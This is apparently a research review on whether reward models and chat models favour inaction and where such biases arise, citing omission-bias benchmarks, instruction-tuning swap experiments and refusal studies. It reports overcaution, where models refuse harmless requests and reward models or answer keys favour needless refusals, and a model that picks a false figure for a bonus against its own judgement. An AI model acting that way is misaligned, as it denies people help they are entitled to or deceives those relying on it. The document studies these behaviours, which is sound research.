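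The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the preference data. Words for identity groups often appear in unsafe prompts and rejected replies, so a reward model may learn to score those words lower wherever they occur. If so, raters and dataset designers introduced the bias, and it should appear in reward models from every family. Pretraining could also contribute, since base models learn from text that contains plenty of prejudice. Nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of these biases like the one Christian and colleagues ran for agency and communion.

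### How strong is the case for pretraining?

Instruction tuning remains a plausible source of the gap in the controlled runs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models trained on the same mix of preference data, starting from a Llama 8B base model and from several post-trained versions of it. All the post-trained versions led to more accurate reward models than the base model, which averaged 64.9. Skills from post-training seemed to carry over to the reward models, so values could too.

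Christian and colleagues can point out that the base models' own word probabilities already show the split, which is convincing evidence of where it first appears. But this doesn't show how much of the final gap comes from pretraining, because each company's instruction tuning could have widened or narrowed the earlier gap. The T5 experiment rules out instruction tuning as the source of the differences it found, but those were not differences in values. Scoring agency and communion words with reward models trained directly from base models would settle the question, and *RewardBench 2* shows that such reward models are practical to train.

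A second worry is that people rarely want one-word answers from a chatbot. Christian and colleagues reply that the result held across all their prompt wordings, and that the 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer replies. That paper searched for longer replies with an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. However, the two- and three-token results it describes come from a single Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that the difference between Llama and Gemma extends to longer replies. Many of the longer strings the algorithm found were also barely grammatical and not something a chatbot would write.

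Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that tests on single words may exaggerate the difference between reward models built on different base models. Their reward models were about equally accurate on the kind of text they had trained on but diverged on other text, and a one-word reply is very different from the full answers in most preference datasets. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model could therefore differ less on ordinary advice. But defaults are still of some concern if few preference pairs compare intervening with leaving things alone, because advice about that choice would then also be unlike the training data, even if its wording were ordinary.

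The limitation hardest to dismiss is that the study covers only two model families, Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues chose them because they dominate RewardBench, and they call for a survey of more base models. Testing a wider range of published reward models would not be enough. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, includes five dedicated reward models, and only one is not derived from Llama or Mistral. That model also had its own preference data, with more than 2.4 million pairs, compared with 80,000 for one of the Llama-based models. A difference between those two models could come from the data as easily as from the base model.

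The evidence makes it likely that starting models influence reward scores and that this influence can outlast a normal amount of preference training. Part of the influence probably comes from pretraining, though this is less certain. The size of the effect in full-length replies is unknown.

### Valuing freedom and favouring action

None of these studies measured whether reward models favour inaction. A reward model that favours agency will not necessarily favour intervening, even though the agency list includes words such as "choice" and "decision". Agency in this sense means pursuing one's own goals, which people can do by leaving a default in place.

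For the woman halfway through her six infusions, a reply that tells her to cancel could appeal to freedom, and a reply that tells her to continue could appeal to success in completing what she started, both of which are agency words. Communion could also support either choice, because she might finish the course for her family's sake or stop so that she feels well enough to enjoy their company. The problem is clearer in a mirrored pair, where swapping the default changes which reply recommends inaction but not the values that each outcome serves.

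The figure of 100,000 pairs doesn't apply to a prior about inaction either, because the number needed would depend on how many of the pairs compare acting with not acting.

A direct test would now be fairly easy because Christian and colleagues have released the reward models from their controlled runs, saved at intervals during training. A researcher could give these models mirrored pairs like the injured deer and estimate δ, the preference for inaction, for each starting model. If δ differed between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models and the difference lasted through training, it would be the first evidence that a preference about inaction can depend on the starting model. If δ were the same in both, they might share a prior about inaction or have none.

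## Do language models favour inaction, and when does it begin?

Many chat models advise people against acting, whatever the outcome, and in comparisons so far they do so more than people do. Researchers disagree about where this bias comes from, though their findings could both be right. One group found a strong omission bias in a chat model but not in its base model. Another found that the cognitive biases of instruction-tuned models depend more on the base model than on the instruction data.

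Psychologists first studied omission bias in people. They usually define it as judging a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Much of the early evidence comes from Ritov and Baron (1990) and Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991). Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents all of those deaths but kills 5 in every 10,000. A parent with a strong omission bias would refuse the vaccine, even though refusing doubles the child's risk of death. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark around difficult choices partly because of Ritov and Baron's finding that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

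*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication and extension of this work, found that people also see acts as more intentional than omissions and as more strongly linked to the outcome (d = 0.21 to 0.58). However, participants associated slightly more regret with inaction, whereas most people in the older experiment about two investors expected more regret from the one who acted. This weakens the idea that human writing teaches base models a simple link between acting and regret.

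Status quo bias is hard to tell apart from omission bias in everyday life, because doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. The injured deer scenario distinguishes the two. The deer is alive and suffering in both versions, so a driver who wanted to preserve the current state would not ask the friend to euthanise it, and would stop a friend who was about to. Lee and colleagues classify that pair of answers as consistent, so a status quo bias doesn't raise a model's omission bias rate in their benchmark unless the model treats a plan already under way as part of the status quo.

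### Thirteen chat models on mirrored pairs

The OMIT benchmark has 218 mirrored pairs, compared with 13 dilemmas in what Lee and colleagues identify as the main earlier test. Each model received the two versions of a scenario in separate calls and had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose inaction both times, and the action bias rate is the share in which it chose to intervene both times. The last column is the omission bias rate minus the action bias rate.

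| Model | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.427 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | −0.164 |

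The omission bias rate can be misleading by itself. A model that answered at random would choose inaction twice in a quarter of the pairs and intervention twice in another quarter, so its omission bias rate would be 0.25 even though it didn't favour inaction. The difference between those two shares would be zero. Measured by this difference, seven of the eight models favour inaction, three of them strongly.

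Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission bias rate and the highest action bias rate. Its preferred outcome changed with the default in 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B, so comparing the two on omission bias alone would wrongly make Gemini look more reliable.

In each of the three open families, the larger model had the lower omission bias rate. Llama's rate fell the most, from 0.491 to 0.110. For Qwen, much of the improvement came from greater consistency in both directions, and the difference between the two directions fell only from 0.190 to 0.151. Lee and colleagues decline to call this a scaling law, since models of different sizes may also differ in training. Still, the two Llama models come from the same developer and release, and probably learned from much the same text. If so, the text alone does not determine how strongly a chat model favours inaction.

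Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6. These models' omission bias rates ranged from 0.060 to 0.252, but GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 had action bias rates slightly higher than their omission bias rates. Of the thirteen models, ten more often chose inaction twice than intervened twice.

These rates come from scenarios that Lee and colleagues chose because they were contentious. They began with 657 usable mirrored pairs and had a language model answer each one in the role of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least one philosopher favoured an outcome in both versions and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. The eight models' omission bias rate averaged about 0.30 on the pairs that passed, 0.17 on a random sample of all 657, and 0.12 on a random sample of the pairs that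 failed, and every model's rates followed this order.

Disagreement among the philosophers seems to matter more than other features of a scenario. Selecting scenarios by that disagreement raised the rate by 0.09 to 0.12, while selecting the ones with the most kinds of harm raised it by only 0.02 to 0.05, and selecting the 218 longest did not reliably raise it. A rate of 0.17 is therefore a better starting point than 0.30 for estimating how often a default would change a chatbot's advice. Even 0.17 is probably too high for everyday questions, because all 657 pairs came from the high-ambiguity part of an older collection.

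### The same model, asked differently

The way a question is put can change these rates more than the choice of model does. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with four sets of instructions, and the averages for the eight models were:

| Instruction | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.300 | 0.062 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 |
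| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the models no longer leaned towards inaction on average, but they still changed their preferred outcome when the default changed in 28% of pairs, about equally often in each direction. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.550 to 0.096 when it reasoned first, but rose from 0.550 to 0.812 when it had to answer, argue the opposite and answer again.

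Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to give a hasty "no" to difficult questions and then produce reasoning that supports it. This explanation fits the results for the two instructions that ask for a tentative answer first, since both made the bias worse. It fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B less well, since stating a principle before answering raised that model's omission bias rate from 0.491 to 0.896.

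The researchers also checked the reasoning in cases where a model had originally chosen inaction in both versions of a question. The model appealed to moral principle in 61% of the cases where step-by-step reasoning made its answers consistent, and in 62% of the cases where it switched to intervening in both versions. Appealing to principles evidently doesn't ensure that a model applies them consistently.

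These results suggest that an LLM judge might favour inaction less if it explains itself before its verdict rather than after. But answering a moral question is a different task from comparing two replies, and nobody seems to have tested judges on the mirrored pairs. A scalar reward model doesn't write out its reasoning, so it can't use this remedy.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

OMIT could partly be measuring a tendency to answer "no", which means inaction in both versions of each pair. Many models have this tendency. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models agree too readily, as people sometimes do in surveys, and instead found a bias towards "no", whether or not "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

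*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the published version of a preprint, gives the best evidence that models favour inaction as well as the word "no". The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and found both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes two follow-up studies in which the models showed both biases again. The first, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and the second used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. People in the second study showed neither bias, so the models' omission bias was not just a copy of human answers to the same questions.

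Newer models have more complicated biases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, independently varying the question wording, option order and option labels. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option, where 1 is the largest possible bias. OMIT's questions end with "Answer yes or no", so both biases would favour "no" and push the model towards apparent omission bias. Its omission bias rate on OMIT was indeed higher than its action bias rate, at 0.179 compared with 0.005.

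But such a strong pull towards "no" should have made Sonnet 4.5 answer "no" to both questions in most OMIT pairs, and it did so in fewer than one in five. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed, while Lee and colleagues asked what it would do. The pull evidently depends on the kind of question, so it is hard to correct OMIT's results with a number from another test.

Huang also found models with the opposite problem. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no pull towards either word, yet it preferred affirmative verdicts (a pull of 0.42) even when the options were just A and B. On OMIT, a model like this could answer "yes" to both versions and appear to favour action. Gemini 2.0 Flash might have this preference, but Huang didn't test it.

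Letting the model answer in its own words avoids all of these problems. Huang had models describe what they would do, and two other models classified each answer. Both classified 97.5% of the answers as a definite decision, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. Running OMIT this way would separate inaction from "no" and produce replies much more like the ones reward models score.

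### A chat model and its base model

The most direct evidence about when the bias begins comes from the last of the four studies by Cheung and colleagues. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on about 10 million choices by participants in 160 psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had induced the biases.

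If this is right, the simplest inheritance account, in which a preference for inaction forms in pretraining and survives fine-tuning, is wrong for Llama 3.1, because its base model showed no such preference.

The base model's result may have a more mundane explanation. Base models are poor at answering questions, and this can hide a bias. Suppose a base model chooses inaction in 80% of the dilemmas whose content it responds to, but it responds to the content of only one in five and answers the rest at random. Overall, it would choose inaction 56% of the time (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), which a small study could easily fail to distinguish from 50%. If chat training then taught it to respond to the content of every dilemma and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 80%, and the training would seem to have created a bias that the base model already had.

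Centaur's result partly addresses this objection. Centaur was trained to answer questions about choices, so it presumably handles the format, and it showed no strong omission bias either. This makes it less likely that any training in answering questions would reveal a strong bias in Llama 3.1. But Centaur learned from human choices, which could have taught it to act as readily as people do, so its result can't show whether the base model had a bias that this training removed.

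Centaur is built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. If the chat version in the comparison was the same size, its strong omission bias is surprising, because Llama 3.1 70B had the second-lowest omission bias rate of the eight models in OMIT's main test. The two studies used different dilemmas and measured the bias differently, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they do suggest that how strong the bias appears depends a good deal on the test.

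Even if chat training did create the bias in Llama 3.1, this comparison doesn't show which part was responsible. It may have been instruction tuning, through example answers written by cautious people, or preference training, perhaps because raters rewarded refusals. Lee and colleagues didn't test training stages but suggest this as a natural next step.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Instructed to Bias* (2024), by Itzhak and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned models often show stronger cognitive biases than their base models, which suggested that instruction tuning was responsible. In 2025 the same group tested where the biases originate. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. The two datasets were Tulu 2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks.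 They used three random seeds for each combination, producing twelve models.

Each model received a score from −1 to 1 on each of 32 biases. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction people's usually do when a question includes irrelevant information, such as an unrelated number. The 32 scores were then used as coordinates to test whether models with the same base model were closer together than models with the same instruction data.

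| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly the groups separate, and 0 means they overlap. Grouping by base model clearly separates the models better than grouping by instruction data. K-means, an algorithm that sorted the models into two groups by their scores alone, also reached 0.104, though a better division might exist. The same pattern appeared in models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

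But 0.104 is a low score. Models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models that shared one, so most of the variation comes from something else. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of these biases, but their results more strongly support the narrower claim that pretraining matters more than the choice between these two instruction datasets. Some of the effect attributed to pretraining could also come from architecture, because T5 and OLMo are built quite differently.

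The study also provides no direct evidence about reward models, because it used instruction data rather than preference pairs. Training on preference pairs might change biases more, because it penalises particular replies, or less, because it is usually shorter.

### Status quo bias varies with the random seed

None of the 32 biases is omission bias. The closest is status quo bias, which the study tested with invented management decisions. The appendix gives a score for each seed:

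| Base model | Trained on Tulu 2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 |
| T5-11B | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

The base model has no clear effect here. Averaged over the other factors, switching from OLMo to T5 raises the score by about 0.20, and switching from Tulu 2 to Flan raises it by about 0.23. Both changes are smaller than the range across seeds in the top-left and bottom-right cells. With identical data and settings, one OLMo model strongly favoured change and another moderately favoured the status quo.

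The publicly released version of T5 trained on Flan scored 0.86, far above the average of 0.19 for the three copies that Itzhak and colleagues made. Their copies used a sample of the Flan data and low-rank updates, and either might explain the difference. They found that biases follow the base model when all 32 biases are taken together, but their experiment does not support this for the bias most like omission bias.

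The difference between Llama's chat and base versions could be partly due to chance, since a new seed can move status quo bias from −0.53 to 0.27. Omission bias may be more stable, but nobody has published the repeated training runs needed to test this.

### Latent and observed bias

Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a model's latent bias from the bias observed in its answers. They propose that pretraining sets the latent bias and that instruction data and random seeds affect how much of it appears in the answers. A test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, shows why this distinction might be useful. The scores after tuning are averages over three seeds.

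| Base model | Before tuning | After Tulu 2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Before tuning, neither score differed significantly from zero. Afterwards, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they had learned from. The base models determined the direction of a bias that neither of them had visibly shown. (The researchers chose this test because the public versions of the two models had already scored in opposite directions, so it isn't a typical case. The new information is that the directions survived the swap.)

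The bias scores before tuning may be close to zero only because the base models could barely answer the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, they scored 28.6% and 23.0% before tuning, where guessing would average 25%, and between 45% and 51% after it. Itzhak and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If it does the same for biases, a base model's bias score near zero is weak evidence that pretraining played no part.

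A latent bias need not be a hidden preference, however. It could be an association that has no effect on choices until fine-tuning attaches a value to it. The invented base models A and B, for example, linked inaction with caution to different degrees. Write a for the strength of that link and w for the weight that fine-tuning puts on caution. The resulting preference for inaction is then

δ = w × a.

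If w is zero, both models look unbiased. Otherwise, the sign of w determines whether they favour inaction or intervention. Pretraining sets a and fine-tuning sets w, so it makes little sense to ask which stage is the real cause of δ.

On this account, the two sets of findings are compatible. Llama's base model could show no omission bias because nothing had yet rewarded caution. Its chat version could show a strong bias because Meta's training rewarded caution, and Centaur could show little because the human choices it learned from rewarded caution less. Meta's training could produce a much weaker omission bias in a different base model.

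The idea that fine-tuning brings out latent biases risks fitting any result, because if no bias appears, one can say that fine-tuning failed to bring it out. The idea becomes testable only if researchers measure *a* before fine-tuning. They could check how closely a base model's internal representation of "let it run" resembles its representation of other cautious advice, use this to predict which base models will produce the largest δ, and only then train the reward models. Itzhak and colleagues instead inferred the latent biases from the same scores that those biases are supposed to explain.

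### One base model, two training recipes

If the bias depends on fine-tuning as well as pretraining, different fine-tuning of the same base model should sometimes produce it and sometimes not. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, found this pattern for a different moral failing, acting against one's own judgement. In one of his 248 scenarios, a hospital administrator can report the true average waiting time of 38 minutes, or enter 29 minutes and secure a bonus that protects three jobs. He asked the model which option was right for the administrator and, in a separate call, had it choose as the administrator. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct identified the honest figure as the right one, but when choosing as the administrator it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 attempts.

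Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also tended to act against its judgement under pressure. The test detected no such tendency in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from the same Llama base model with its own training recipe. The difference must therefore come from what the developers did after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining does not settle whether a model acts on its own moral judgement.

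He also followed OLMo 3 through its training and found that the gap was already present after instruction tuning. Preference training with DPO didn't enlarge it. The final stage, reinforcement learning, increased it slightly, but that may only reflect the model becoming more confident in all its answers. If omission bias developed in the same way, the preference data would not be its source.

That assumption is doubtful, because these scenarios pit honesty or fairness against temptation, and the wrong option is often an act. The gap between judgement and action is also modest. Among the scenarios where OLMo 3's behaviour could reveal a gap, the model acted against its judgement in 19%, compared with 10% when the pressure was removed. The paper also mentions a 2025 study by Strakhov and Claude that is closer to the question of inaction. In that study, nine chat models faced each dilemma both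 as observer and as agent. When a model's choice changed between the two roles, it became less interventionist in 48.5% of cases and bolder in 36.5%.

Reblitz-Richardson's methods may be more useful here than his findings. When he tested models without chat formatting, which was the only way he could test base models, he treated a model as not engaging with the question if the answer options together received less than half of its probability. He also told each chat model to choose the wrong option, to see how large a gap the test could register. Checks like these would make a finding of no omission bias in a base model much more convincing. To adapt the second check for a base model, researchers might show it a few solved dilemmas in which someone always chooses inaction, and confirm that its omission bias score rises.

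He also found that removing the markers that normally surround a chat message reversed the sign of the gap the two Ai2 models showed when nothing was at stake. Base models never learned those markers, so a researcher comparing a base model with a chat model has to either give one of them an unfamiliar format or use a different format for each. Either choice could create a difference between the models or hide one.

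### What "persist" should mean

The word "persist" suggests that a leaning exists before fine-tuning and is still there afterwards. If fine-tuning turns an association into a preference, only the association persists and the preference is new. The base model would still be part of the cause, and two reward models trained on the same preference data could still differ because of it. So this counts as persistence in the sense that matters for reward scores, but a test that looks for the same preference before and after would miss it. The three possibilities predict different results:

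| What happens to the leaning | Base models | Reward models trained from them on the same preference data |
|---|---|---|
| It survives | Already favour inaction to different degrees | Differ in the same order as the base models |
| Fine-tuning brings it out | May show no preference | Differ, and different preference data can reverse the order |
| Fine-tuning creates it | May show no preference | Favour inaction about equally |

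The Llama comparison is evidence against the bias simply surviving from pretraining, though it covers only one model family and the doubts about format still apply. The belief bias scores are a good example of fine-tuning bringing out a bias, but the status quo scores are too noisy to favour any of the three possibilities. Separating the last two also requires base models to have different associations, because an association they all shared would make their reward models favour inaction about equally in both cases.

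A base model that shows no omission bias on yes-or-no dilemmas may therefore still not be a safe starting point for a reward model. A later change to the preference data, such as adding many pairs that reward caution, could bring out a strong preference for inaction in the reward model.

A bias towards inaction that begins in instruction tuning would also matter, though it wouldn't be a pretraining prior, because most developers build reward models from instruction-tuned models. The bias would then be present before any training on preference pairs. Researchers could test when it begins by running mirrored pairs on the OLMo 3 checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson used, with free-text answers for the chat versions and solved examples for the base model. They could then train one reward model from the base checkpoint and another from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, using the same preference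 pairs, and compare δ. If only the second reward model favoured inaction, instruction tuning would be the likelier source. If both favoured it equally, instruction tuning could not be the explanation, which would leave pretraining and the preference pairs as possible causes.

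## How reward models and judges score refusals, familiar words and mentioned alternatives

A chatbot that refuses a request is choosing inaction. Researchers have measured how reward models and LLM judges score refusals and familiar wording, though familiar wording is a much looser stand-in for defaults. All of this evidence concerns the form of a reply, whereas a prior about unchosen options concerns the course of action that a reply recommends. The results for refusals mostly suggest that the scoring patterns come from preference data, while pretraining could play a larger part in the results for familiar wording.

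### How preference data reward refusing

Harmlessness data are preference pairs that train a reward model to give dangerous replies low scores. In a typical pair, one reply explains how to make a bomb, the other declines, and the rater prefers the refusal. With enough of these pairs, a reward model will score refusals highly even if its base model had no leaning towards them. Revel and colleagues saw this in one reward model, where the extra training that sharply raised its estimate for harmlessness also made it reward refusals more.

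*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how safety training can make chat models refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Models without safety training don't refuse these harmless requests, though they may also answer dangerous ones. This suggests that much of the tendency to refuse comes from later training.

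Benchmarks for reward models test whether a model wrongly prefers refusals to harmless requests or answers to harmful ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct choice is the informative reply. It also has 284 harmful requests where the correct choice is the refusal. *RewardBench* (2024) uses both kinds of question from a collection called XSTest. The table shows results from the *RewardBench* paper, giving the percentage of requests for which each of six reward models preferred the refusal.

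| Reward model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 58.4 | 69 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 91.6 | 43.2 | 67 |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 100.0 | 12.8 | 56 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4 | 6.4 | 52 |
| UltraRM-13b | 66.2 | 5.2 | 36 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 51.3 | 7.6 | 29 |

A reward model that made no mistakes would prefer the refusal for every harmful request and for no harmless one, so its average would be 50. The average is therefore a little like δ in a mirrored pair, because it reflects a preference for refusing whether or not the request is harmful. Qwen's model leans towards refusing by 19 points and UltraRM leans towards answering by 14. *RewardBench* describes the Qwen model as inclined to choose a refusal for every request, which is a slight overstatement because the model preferred the answer for 42% of the harmless requests.

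These six models differ in base model, preference data and training method, so the table doesn't show what causes their leanings. A more informative comparison in the same paper is between two versions of Zephyr 7B that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. One scored 74.3 on safety and the other 61.0, a gap the paper attributes to the removal of refusals from the data. Here, changing the preference data was enough to alter how a model scored refusals, though both versions are implicit reward models and scalar ones might respond differently. Zephyr 7B Gemma scored lower still, at 52.9, but it differs in both base model and instruction tuning, so the base model may not be the reason.

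A high benchmark score doesn't rule out a leaning towards refusal. *RewardBench 2* gives each of its 450 safety questions one noncompliant reply and three compliant ones. Only the noncompliant reply counts as correct, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would presumably score very well. The leading models score between 88% and 97% on these questions, but those scores don't show whether the models also prefer refusals when a request is harmless.

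The answer key sometimes marks a needless refusal as correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a question asking for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The reply marked correct refuses on copyright grounds, while a reply marked wrong offers an outline for fan fiction. The audit flagged only six of the safety questions, fewer than in any other part of the benchmark it reviewed, so such errors can have little effect on the overall scores. But if similar labels are common in training data, they would teach a reward model to favor refusals even for harmless requests.

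### Judges are more lenient than users

Ordinary users dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt, see replies from two chatbots and pick the better one. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for normal replies. Users were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with the request.

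In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of replies. He separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or illegality, from technical ones, in which the chatbot says it lacks something it needs, such as live data. He sorted them with a classifier that was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and was 88% accurate. The last two rows of the table show how much a refusal changes a reply's chance of winning, adjusted for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and whether the other reply also refused or gave a warning.

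| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins per loss, normal replies | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Wins per loss, ethical refusals | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Wins per loss, technical refusals | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted effect of an ethical refusal | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Adjusted effect of a technical refusal | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 27% when Llama was, compared with 8% when users judged. These win rates exaggerate the disagreement because users declared many more ties, but the model judges were clearly more lenient on the other measures too.

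These results fit a preference for ethical reasons better than a general preference for inaction. Both judges still preferred normal replies to refusals of either kind. After the adjustments, they were also no more lenient than users towards technical refusals, and Llama was harsher. A general preference for inaction should have benefited both kinds of refusal, since a technical refusal leaves the user with just as little help as an ethical one. Pasch suspects that the preference for ethical reasons comes from safety training, but notes that his study can't identify the cause.

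The gap may have other causes. The users wrote the prompts themselves and presumably wanted answers, whereas the judges compared replies to other people's questions. Judges may also see more harm in a request, which would give them more reason to approve of refusing it. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether chatbots help people get around unjust or absurd rules, compared an LLM judge's labels with those of two human reviewers on 200 cases. The judge and the reviewers almost always agreed on whether a reply had refused, but the judge found harm more often. The judge in that study labeled replies rather than choosing between them, so this explanation of Pasch's result remains a guess.

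Users mainly penalize a reply for not answering, and caution by itself lowers its win rate very little. Replies with ethical disclaimers, which raise a concern and then help anyway, won 38% of the time. This was slightly above the rate for normal replies, though the adjusted figure was about 6 points below it.

Preference pairs labelled by people like the users of Chatbot Arena would teach a reward model to score refusals lower, while harmlessness pairs would teach it to score them higher. If a finished reward model favours refusals, that may therefore be due more to the mix of pairs than to the text its base model learned from.

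### Refusing is not the same as advising inaction

When the infusion patient asks what to do, a chatbot can advise her to continue, advise her to stop, or decline to advise her. Suppose a reward model scores the first two replies at 1.0 and the third at 2.0. Its δ is zero because it scores the two courses of action equally, even though it scores refusing much higher. A reward model could also have a large δ and score refusals low, because "let the appointments go ahead" is a complete answer that recommends inaction.

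The two leanings can still have the same effect. If the chatbot declines to advise and the patient does nothing, her infusions continue. If her appointments lapsed unless she renewed them, the same refusal would end her treatment. A chatbot trained on this reward model would leave many people on their default without recommending it. Tests that offer only two pieces of advice would miss this, so it would be worth scoring a refusal too.

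Harmlessness data could also create a real δ. Suppose a feature of the network is 1 for refusals, 0.2 for advice to leave things alone and 0 for advice to intervene, perhaps because refusals and advice against acting share a lot of wording. If harmlessness pairs raise the weight on this feature to 2, advice to leave things alone gains 0.4 over advice to intervene, even though no rater compared the two. A researcher who found this δ might well mistake it for a prior that persisted from pretraining.

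Removing the refusals from the preference data would help to find out. If δ fell from 0.4 to about zero in a reward model trained on the remaining pairs, the refusals must have been necessary for it. Pretraining could still have contributed the 0.2, which measures how similarly the network represents refusing and advising against acting. Repeating the comparison with a second base model would test that. If the refusals added 0.4 to δ with one base model and 0.1 with the other, then δ would depend on both the preference data and the base model. The two Zephyr models show that the filtering is practical, but *RewardBench* compared them on benchmark scores, such as those for safety and chat, which don't measure δ.

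### Common words and reversed questions

Defaults are often what ordinarily happens, so a preference for the familiar could be mistaken for a preference for defaults. Christian and colleagues tested for a preference for familiar words in the ten reward models that had scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. They compared each word's score with its frequency in written and spoken English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could by itself link score to frequency, so they repeated the analysis after adjusting for how positive or negative each word was. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

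| Question | Before adjusting for sentiment | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The popularity of positive words seems to explain most of the link for the best thing. It can't explain the link for the worst thing, because positive words are bad answers to that question, and adjusting for sentiment made the link slightly more widespread. The number of reward models showing the link is a crude measure. "Best" and "greatest" mean almost the same, and the scores for the two questions were highly correlated, yet after the adjustment five reward models showed the link for "greatest" and only two for "best". Still, something other than sentiment appears to favour common words, at least in some reward models and for some questions.

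Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. They suggest that word frequencies may have carried over from the base models into the reward models, even though preference training is supposed to teach something separate from how common a word is. They did not test this explanation and call for more work on it.

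A reward model that favours common words does not necessarily favour defaults, because people often write about things that rarely happen and leave out things that happen all the time. "Murdered" appears far more often on the web than "breathed". A reward model that favoured familiar text would favour the decisions people write about, and they rarely write about uneventful defaults. For the infusion patient, the effect could go either way, because stories about people who bravely finish a course of treatment and stories about people who decide they have had enough may both be familiar.

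In the same experiment, whether the question asked for the best or the worst affected how sharply the reward models distinguished among words. When asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten gave scores that differed more between a mildly positive word and a very positive one than between a mildly negative word and a very negative one. When asked for the worst thing, the models on average became more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five showed the effect clearly.

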